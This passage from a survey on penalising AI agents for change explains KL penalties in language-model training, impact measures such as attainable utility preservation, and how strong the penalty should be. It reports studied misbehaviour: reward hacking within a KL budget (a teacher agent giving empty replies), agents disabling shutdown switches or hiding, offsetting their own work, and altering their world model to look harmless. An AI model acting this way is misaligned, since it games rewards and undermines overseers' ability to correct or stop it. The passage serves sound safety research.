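Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that gave the best of these texts 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but gained only about 0.026 in average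 reward.

The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, because earlier experiments found that too much optimisation lowers true quality even when rewards seem light-tailed. However, their theorem shows only that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, not that training will find them.

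A cap on the reward would prevent the problem, but it can also remove useful incentives. A trading agent, for instance, would have no incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses beyond the cap.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

The reference policy for a language model is usually a model that has learned to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to such a model does not guarantee staying close to the humans it imitates. Suppose a technician never sets the valve to 100, but an imitator that has seen only some of the technician's work gives that setting a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the technician.

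The problem is worst in new situations. A careful imitator with no data on power cuts must assign some probability to the technician responding by leaving the valve at 100 for ever. Suppose it assigns this simple pattern a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that adopts the pattern incurs a total KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. After a few minutes at 100, the imitator assigns a high probability to the valve staying there, so continuing adds almost nothing to the divergence. Over 1,000 minutes the average is 0.007 nats per minute.

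Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that uses every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays within a limit. That limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward, not on how long the agent acts. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

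They tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), while the original model wrote the student's. The reward measured how positive the student sounded. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the reward model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies, and later ones used little. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the original model's teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

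A KL budget of 10 nats would let an agent always do something that the reference policy does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the KL divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence.

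The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The proof relies on behaviour being simple because it earns a high reward, whereas silence in the experiment was simple for a different reason. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody could build.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the true human policy is among the models, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the human. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large language model, and the method would also prevent the agent from finding strategies that no human would plausibly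 use.

### Language-model training in 2025 and 2026

Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe for training models to reason, drops it on the grounds that training for long reasoning moves a model far from its starting point anyway. DAPO also replaces the learned reward model, which is prone to hacking, with a rule that checks the final answer. That removes much of the original reason for the penalty, though a rule can have loopholes too. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO, and *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models that use tools, sets the penalty weight to 0.

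Other developers keep the KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) applies it to every token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects a bias in the usual estimate of KL divergence, and discards bad answers from training if the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated them.

Some training methods keep the penalty but update the reference policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy so that the model can explore further. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does the same when the penalty begins to dominate the objective and learning slows. With these resets, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes instead of its total distance from the original. Even if a model can move only 5 nats between resets, its distance from the original after ten resets has no fixed limit.

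*APO* (2025) trained a model that handles images and text with and without the penalty. The model's reasoning improved faster without the penalty, but its performance later declined. With the penalty, it improved more slowly and steadily, and did better on general tests outside the training task.

Where the penalty is applied matters here, as it does for robots. PPO recipes usually put it in the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that a separate loss for each token ignores how that token affects the divergence of later tokens.

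### KL divergence and forgetting

A small KL divergence may also protect a model's existing skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Some models learned by imitating supplied answers, and others by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept far more of their earlier abilities.

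The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model on the new task, KL(π₀‖π). It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, measures of change in the network's weights explained at most 58%. The usual penalty uses the reverse direction, KL(π‖π₀), which explained almost as much, at 93%.

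Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the result to the source of the training answers. A reinforcement learner trains on answers it already sometimes gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. An imitator may have to copy answers it would never have given. In the small experiment, they also constructed the set of correct answers closest to the original model. A model trained to imitate those answers forgot even less than the reinforcement learners.

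Later tests found a weaker connection between KL divergence and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation was 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six results for each combination of model and task. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported that removing the KL penalty from two methods changed forgetting little. This result is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' account, since their reinforcement learners stayed close to the original model without a penalty.

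An average over many tokens can also hide important changes. *FIPO* (2026) cites an analysis in which reinforcement learning left the model's output probabilities unchanged in more than 98% of steps and altered a few critical tokens, which KL divergence failed to locate.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models to be safe and then trained them further on school mathematics. Their safety scores fell as the KL divergence from the safe model grew. Most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token. Over 256 tokens, that limit would add up to 77 nats, nearly four times the larger budget in the silent-teacher experiment.

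According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), keeping a policy close to its earlier version on a new task protects an old skill only if the two tasks are similar enough. An agent might set the valve exactly as before on mild days but behave completely differently on freezing nights. The paper proves that a small KL divergence on the old task limits the loss of performance there, but a developer needs data from the old task to measure that divergence.

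## Penalising effects on the world instead of actions

The size of an action change can be a poor guide to the damage it does. Suppose a valve opens on a scale from 0 to 100. On a freezing night it is set to 1, and a trickle of warm water keeps the pipe from freezing. If the agent changes the setting to 0, the pipe bursts before morning. In summer, while the water is off at the mains, the agent can change the setting from 0 to 100 with no effect. A squared action-change penalty is 1 for the change that bursts the pipe and 10,000 for the harmless one. A KL penalty depends on how rarely the reference policy makes each change, which may also be unrelated to damage.

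An impact measure penalises the result of an action rather than the action itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits its design into two separate choices, the baseline and the measure of deviation. The measure of deviation turns the difference between the actual state s and the baseline state s′ into a number d, and at each step the agent loses λ times d in reward.

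They prefer a penalty to a limit because some tasks require permanent changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against irreversible changes would forbid it however much people wanted one. With a suitable λ, the reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving a few seconds does not outweigh the penalty for walking through a vase and breaking it.

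### An AI that leaves the world as it was

The idea is older than these gridworld methods. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed to give a powerful AI the objective

U = u − μR

where u is its task, R its impact and μ the penalty weight. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous success.

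Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The harder part is the measure, since any action at all rearranges atoms. They would describe the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and define

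R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

where V runs over the possible combinations of values. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates how its being on changes their probabilities. The hope is that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of them.

Measuring impact with probabilities avoids penalising the AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob because the breakfast included apricots, and Alice wins by one vote. The breakfast decided the election, but it hardly changed either candidate's chance of winning as estimated beforehand, so its impact counts as low.

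A useful AI has to have some impact, so Armstrong and Levinstein spend much of the paper on ways to allow the desired kind. In one, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each computes one coordinate and considers only worlds in which the other AI is off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so a correct coordinate has no impact there, but the two coordinates together deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

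Choosing the variables also requires judgements about human values. Naiff and Goel repeat a later example of Armstrong's, in which the measure counts only large objects such as planets. An AI might calculate that its work will slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. The death of every human would be trivial compared with that much displaced mass. Naiff and Goel still hope that impact is easier to specify than value, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is good will agree that it matters. A cautious designer can also treat an act as high-impact if anyone does, since overestimating impact would reduce the AI's performance but not its safety.

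### Three baselines and their faults

The starting state is the easiest baseline to define, because the designer only has to record it. But when anything other than the agent changes the world, the penalty counts those changes too. In a test environment called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent has to cross the restaurant, which takes the same time whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, the starting state can never be reached again, so a penalty for departing from it gives the agent a reason to take the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A heating agent would interfere if it kept reopening a valve that the caretaker had closed for the weekend.

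The usual fix is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the meal no longer counts against the agent. But the agent then needs a model of the world without it, and even a good model may not help if the world is chaotic. Lindner and colleagues point out that where small disturbances grow, as they do in weather, almost any action leads to a very different future than inaction would. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one fails to prevent real damage. They recommend comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, but in 2021 they knew of no working impact penalty that did so.

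Measuring change against inaction from the start also gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another test environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break if the agent does nothing. The agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every later step. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

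*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) removed the incentive with a third baseline, stepwise inaction. The agent compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the state it has already reached. Rescuing the vase counts as a change once, when it happens, and putting the vase back would count as a new change.

This baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would fall even if the agent did nothing at that step. The fix is to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after doing nothing, and compare the results. In both simulations, the agent stays idle from then on. These simulations, called inaction rollouts, require a model of the environment. They also misjudge any action that only makes sense as part of a series. Lindner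 and colleagues note that an agent considering a jump has to assume in the rollout that it will do nothing about the landing.

Even with rollouts, stepwise inaction does not prevent all delayed damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that leaves a house to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, and the agent incurs the penalty then. Once it is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door, even though people want it to offset the damage in this case.

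That paper therefore returns to inaction from the start and relies on the task reward to prevent the harmful kind of offsetting. The designer would reward every step on which the vase is off the belt, instead of the act of lifting it. Lindner and colleagues see several problems with this. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the work's side effects. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done also has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest instead that the agent should not undo the effects caused by reaching its goal, but should be free to undo everything else. That requires a causal graph of the environment, and they had no version for tasks without a single goal.

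Both inaction baselines fail if doing nothing is disastrous, as it is for an agent that drives a car. If that agent spills coffee in the car, it incurs no penalty, because doing nothing would have crashed the car and spilled the coffee anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to define such a baseline for each task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a baseline proposed by Kosoy that might apply more widely, the performance expected from an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

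### Measuring the deviation

An obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = γ^N

where N is the number of steps that the fastest route takes. If chance plays a part, R is the highest expected value that any policy achieves, and if there is no route at all it is 0. The unreachability of the baseline is then 1 − R(s; s′). It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

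*Relative reachability* counts how much the agent has closed off. It is the average loss of reachability over all states x, compared with the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach and so adds to the penalty. The price is computation, because the agent needs a number for every pair of states, and a world with a million states has a trillion pairs.

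*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1 to R_N, which the agent does not pursue but learns to evaluate. For each of them it learns Q_i(s, a), the Q-value of taking action a now and pursuing that goal from then on. The penalty for an action is the total change in these Q-values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

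penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

To make the result independent of the units, Turner and colleagues divide it by the total value of doing nothing:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The reasoning is that the designer's true goal is unknown, but a change that makes many other goals harder to achieve probably makes that one harder too. If the agent preserves its ability to pursue those other goals, the designer can correct the reward later and the agent will still be able to do what the designer wanted.

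Relative reachability penalises only lost abilities, while AUP also penalises gains. An agent that expects someone to switch it off could hide to keep abilities it would lose by doing nothing. Keeping them counts as a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. However, Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalising gains can also discourage useful improvements.

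The *future-tasks method* turns the penalty into a bonus for leaving the world fit for the next job. Where chance plays no part, the agent receives

β · D · Σ F(i) γ^max(n_i, n_i′)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be to reach goal i, n_i is the number of steps the agent would need from its current state, and n_i′ is the number it would need from the baseline state. β is the weight, and D is 1 at the end of the run and 1 − γ before it. If the agent breaks a vase that a future task needs, n_i becomes infinite and that task's part of the bonus disappears. If the task is impossible in the baseline too, for example because the customer has eaten the sushi it needs, the agent gains nothing by preserving the sushi.

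Without the comparison to a baseline, the agent would interfere with almost any irreversible event. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two states, where doing nothing leads irreversibly from the first to the second. At γ = 0.99, the agent prefers to block the change unless future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to need the second state as the first. They prove that with the baseline, the bonus never gives the agent a reason to interfere in a deterministic world. In a random world, the right comparison is less clear. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should not intervene in the cases where the visitor would knock it over, and should avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. To do this, the agent would have to know which case it was in, which it usually can't outside a simulator.

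### An AUP penalty by hand

An agent moves through a room of six squares. It starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, which does not end the run. A vase stands in the way, and the agent breaks it by walking through the vase's square.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Agent | Vase | Exit |
| Bottom row | Empty | Watering spot | Switch |

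The two auxiliary goals are to water the vase from the square below it, which is possible only while the vase is intact, and to press the switch in the corner. Each gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal's square, and γ is 0.9. A goal is therefore worth 1 if the agent reaches it on its first move, 0.9 on its second, 0.81 on its third and 0.729 on its fourth.

If the agent waits, it needs two more moves to reach the watering spot, so that goal is worth 0.81. The switch is three moves away, so it is worth 0.729. The other values in the table are calculated the same way.

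| Auxiliary goal | Wait | Step right, through the vase | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the vase | 0.81 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Press the switch | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Total change from waiting | 0 | 0.891 | 0.171 |
| Divided by 0.81 + 0.729 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Breaking the vase incurs about five times the penalty of the harmless step. The harmless step is still penalised because it brings the agent closer to both goals, and AUP counts gains as well as losses. If AUP counted only losses, the harmless step would have no penalty and the step through the vase would have a penalty of 0.53.

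The detour takes four moves instead of two, so its small penalties add up. Over the whole route, with later steps discounted, the penalties total 0.37 for the detour and 0.68 for the direct route. The exit is worth 0.73 by the detour and 0.90 directly. The agent therefore goes around the vase if

0.73 − 0.37λ > 0.90 − 0.68λ

which holds when λ is above about 0.55. Above about 1.97, the penalty on the detour exceeds the reward for the exit, and the agent does best to stay where it is.

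Much of the penalty on the detour comes from the low discount factor. At γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used, a step towards a goal raises its value by 0.4% instead of 11%, so ordinary walking incurs almost no penalty.

### The gridworld tests

The first experiments used worlds of this kind, small enough for the agent to learn a separate value for each state. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) trained agents with every combination of the three baselines and three of the measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility), with 20 runs of 10,000 episodes each. In Sushi, the starting-state baseline made agents take the dish with relative reachability or attainable utility. With unreachability they left it alone, but only because the penalty was at its maximum whatever they did.

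Unreachability failed with every baseline in the box-pushing test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Even on the safe route, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. The penalty is therefore 1 on both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one, which wedges the box in a corner. The other two measures led it to take the safe route.

With the vase on the belt, the baseline of inaction from the start led to offsetting in most versions of the penalty. An exception was relative reachability with no discounting and only losses counted, which doesn't penalise lifting the vase off the belt in the first place because that action is reversible. Stepwise inaction avoided offsetting in every version. However, the tests favoured the penalties because Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for each one using the hidden score that measures what the designer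 really wants. The results therefore show that a good weight exists, but they don't show that a designer would find it.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five tasks. An agent earned 1 for completing the task, and a hidden score deducted 2 for the side effect. The auxiliary set had 30 reward functions with random values for each state, and λ was 0.67. The table shows which agents behaved as well as possible.

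| Agent | Doesn't wedge a crate | Doesn't bump a person | Accepts shutdown | Doesn't undo its rescue | Doesn't block a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with a model for rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction from the start | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
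| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The failures match the faults of the baselines. The shutdown task also shows how much a rollout can affect the measured change. Someone will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. Without a model, the agent measures a change of 1. With a rollout, it compares running for ever with being off and measures a change of 250.

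The comparison is weak evidence about relative reachability itself. That agent used inaction from the start as its baseline and counted only losses, which explains both of its failures, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's other design choices. More surprisingly, the auxiliary goals hardly had to resemble the designer's, since five random ones were enough to prevent side effects. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the run and with it every auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly 1, and no agent with λ above 1 finished.

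The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues compared future tasks with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. It added puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls on the way. Collecting a coin removes it, so the task itself is irreversible. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode or, for Sushi, the average number of interferences.

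| Bonus | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agent rewarded for being able to return lost that bonus when it collected the first coin, so it then had no incentive to avoid side effects. The exact future-tasks method with a baseline performed perfectly wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on the puzzle with three coins and three boxes. The neural network could handle that puzzle and prevented about two thirds of the side effects. This time, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight without using the hidden score. They took the largest weight that still let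 the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network.

### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

The gridworlds had dozens of states and one possible accident each. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, which one careless step can destroy. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random.

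The hidden side-effect score compares the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent. Because the game can be chaotic, the score uses average densities over 1,000 successive states instead of single states. A pattern that moves a short distance adds little to the score, while one that vanishes adds a lot.

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels without spawners, it reduced side effects but lowered performance somewhat, and larger penalty weights stopped the agent from finishing. On levels with spawners, the agent incurred large penalties for cells it had not created, and it would destroy the spawners when it could to keep the grid as it was. This is another example of interference, and it arose in an environment that nobody had designed to show it.

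*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first took random actions for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress each observation into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning the Q-values for this reward. It trained on the real task for the last 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

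| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns among spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent penalised for any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks, but earned less reward. On those levels almost nothing moves unless the agent disturbs it, so the starting state is nearly the same as the baseline in the hidden score. When spawners were present, the agent usually earned no reward.

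Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary reward can protect green cells because the values of different goals rise and fall together, so an action that ruins one usually ruins many. Their results fit this explanation only in part. When they replaced the trained network with a random formula, side effects still fell by 48% among the spawners but only slightly elsewhere. So the reward, though arbitrary with respect to the task, depended on a network that had learned the regularities of the environment. They also could not explain the results with four or eight auxiliary rewards, which were unexpected because larger sets had reduced side effects in the gridworlds.

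The agents were usually trained on eight levels at a time and tested on the same levels. Side effects tended to increase with more levels, but even when every episode took place on a new level, the worst version of AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO. An agent trained with AUP can still make mistakes that seriously damage the environment during training.

### Harm, help and the agent's own model

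All these measures penalise change whether it is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose agent incurs a penalty for every kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a lot of harmless oxygen and another produces a smaller amount of toxic waste, so the agent chooses the toxic one. No value of λ corrects this, because a high value shuts down the plant and a lower one doesn't change which reaction the agent chooses. The same penalty would discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so cost nothing. In AUP, a designer could choose auxiliary goals that reflect which effects matter, but this requires specifying values, which the method was meant to avoid.

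AUP and future tasks also measure the agent's abilities rather than those of the people around it, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. If the heating agent locks the tenants out of the boiler room and keeps a key, it can still do everything it could before. Naiff and Goel note that a sufficiently powerful agent could even make drastic changes and remain able to reverse them, so its own options would hardly shrink. Under the 2026 paper's approach, the agent may consider only actions whose harm to people is acceptable, and it pursues its own task among those.

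Every method here also depends on the agent's model of the world, which supplies both the baseline and the predicted effect. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent could benefit from changing this model so that its plans appear harmless. Genuine improvements to the model can also make an impact measure fail, if the features that defined low impact no longer correspond to anything in the model. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact, so that updates to the agent's model don't affect it, but they expect that a capable agent might learn to exploit the classifier's errors.

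### What changes, not how fast

An impact penalty does not make an agent change its actions gradually. Suppose the heating agent's auxiliary goals are to warm each floor of the building to 18 degrees. After moving the valve from 40 to 50 in one step, it can still reach these goals about as well as before, so the AUP penalty is near zero and does not deter the jump. An action-change penalty discourages that jump but hardly restrains a slow drift from 40 to 0, which ends with a burst pipe. An AUP agent with a good enough model would incur almost all of its penalty at the last step of that drift, however slowly it got there.

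In the room with the vase, too, the agent gains nothing by going slowly. Waiting between steps incurs no penalty, but it does not reduce the penalty for the next step either. Naiff and Goel describe a method by Charlie Griffin and others in which speed drops out entirely. At each step the agent pays for any increase in its distance from the baseline and gets a refund for any decrease:

γ · d(next state) − d(present state)

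Over a run that starts at the baseline, the discounted sum of these terms simplifies to γ^T · d(final state), where T is the length of the run. An agent that makes the change in one jump therefore receives the same total penalty as one that takes ten steps, if they end in the same state at the same time.

A designer who wants slow movement and few side effects therefore needs both penalties. The impact penalty discourages changes that no technician could reverse in time, while the action-change penalty spreads the remaining changes over a longer period, leaving time to notice mistakes.

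### The work in 2026

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies the AUP penalty to the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects side effects with language models that call software tools, and mentions a proposal that a tool's interface should declare what the tool changes. This would give an agent some of the knowledge that the gridworld agents got from a perfect model. In the paper's experiments, models trained on both good and bad tool calls did no better than models trained on the good examples alone.

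Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure harm to individuals instead of change. Their baseline is a reference action a′, such as the milder of two treatments. The harm rate of another action a is the probability that it leaves a person worse off than a′ would have:

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

where Y is the outcome and x the person's present condition. The agent maximises the discounted sum of Y − β · HR, so β is again a penalty weight. Unlike AUP, the method does not penalise improvements.

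In their illustration, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter. An average reward does not reveal this harm, because large gains for some patients outweigh the losses of others.

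Nobody can observe the same patient with and without surgery, so the harm rate has to come from a statistical model. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, it is

Φ([r(a′) − r(a)] / σ), with σ² = σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρσ_aσ_a′

where r is the average outcome of an action, σ_a and σ_a′ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes for the same person. Suppose that moving the valve to 50 instead of leaving it at 40 raises a tenant's comfort by 1 on average, and that both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is 0, the move harms 24% of tenants. If ρ is 0.5, it harms 16%. The data cannot reveal ρ, so Li and colleagues advise trying a range of values.

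They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four combinations of drugs. These are the estimates for ρ = 0:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Trained without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 27% |
| β = 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| β = 5 | 5.11 | 8% |
| β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

At β = 5, the penalty cut the harm rate by 70% and the outcome by 16%. The result did not depend much on ρ. But the harm rates in the table come from the same kind of estimate that the agent learned to minimise, so an error in the model could make the policy look safer than it is.

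The baseline is also stepwise. Each month, the agent compares a treatment with the reference action, given the patient's current condition, and counts only harm to that month's outcome. A drug that works well now but rules out a better treatment next year adds nothing to this month's harm rate. The loss isn't counted next year either, because the treatment and the reference action then both start from the patient's reduced options. The lost outcomes still lower the agent's expected return, but the harm penalty does not include them, just as a penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline does not include the vase behind the open door.

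## Setting the strength of the penalty

All the penalties described so far multiply a measure of change by a weight λ. In most of the experiments, researchers chose λ by trying several values and keeping the best. That takes many trials and is safe only if a bad trial does no lasting damage. A designer who can't run many trials or risk a bad one has to reason about λ beforehand or find a safer way to search.

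### What λ is measured in

λ converts change into reward, so its value depends on the units of both. Suppose an engineer relabels the valve's dial to run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. A move of 10 points becomes a move of 0.1, its square drops from 100 to 0.01, and λ has to be 10,000 times as large to produce the same behaviour. The units of the reward matter too. Turner and colleagues prove that if a designer multiplies the reward by some number, an AUP agent's best policy stays the same as long as λ grows by the same factor.

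A penalty weight that suits one task may not suit another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments to find the largest one that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level. That weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. Ramirez and colleagues add that a coefficient's effect is often non-linear, so it is hard to predict what doubling it will do even within one task.

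Dividing the penalty by a natural reference amount removes some of this arbitrariness. AUP divides by the total value of doing nothing, which cancels the units of the auxiliary rewards, but the result still depends on where their zero point is set. In the room with the vase, adding 1 to both auxiliary rewards at every step makes neither goal easier or harder to reach, but at γ = 0.9 it raises each Q-value by 10. The divisor grows from 1.5 to 21.5, so the scaled penalty for breaking the vase drops from 0.58 to 0.04.

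Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action, which avoids this problem. In the same room, breaking the vase then has 5.2 times the penalty of a harmless step down, whatever constant the designer adds. λ becomes the reward needed to offset one mild action, a quantity a person can at least think about. The mild action must have a nonzero penalty in every state, or the agent would divide by zero.

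A reference action also helps set λ for the valve. If a 1-point adjustment is worth making only when it earns an extra 0.5 of reward, then λ is 0.5. With a quadratic penalty, the same λ gives a 10-point jump a penalty of 50, so the designer should check a large move as well as a small one.

### Lowering λ from a safe start

Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight λ so large that the AI does nothing, then reducing it until the AI does something useful. In the room with the vase, the agent takes the detour only when λ is between about 0.55 and 1.97. If a designer starts at 10 and keeps halving λ, it reaches 1.25 and the agent takes the detour. If a designer starts at 5 and divides by ten, λ skips that range and lands on 0.5, and the agent breaks the vase.

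Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that the procedure is safe, because a designer might lower the weight a million times with no effect and then skip the safe range on the next step. There may also be no safe range. Suppose the auxiliary goals hardly depended on the vase, so that the direct route had a total penalty of 0.40 instead of 0.68. The agent would then start to walk through the vase when λ fell below 2.25, before the detour became worthwhile at 1.97, and no value of λ would produce the detour. Armstrong and Levinstein fear that there could be no safe range for powerful AIs in general. People might report and discuss anything such an AI did, which could affect economic policy and the future of AI, so every useful action would count as high-impact.

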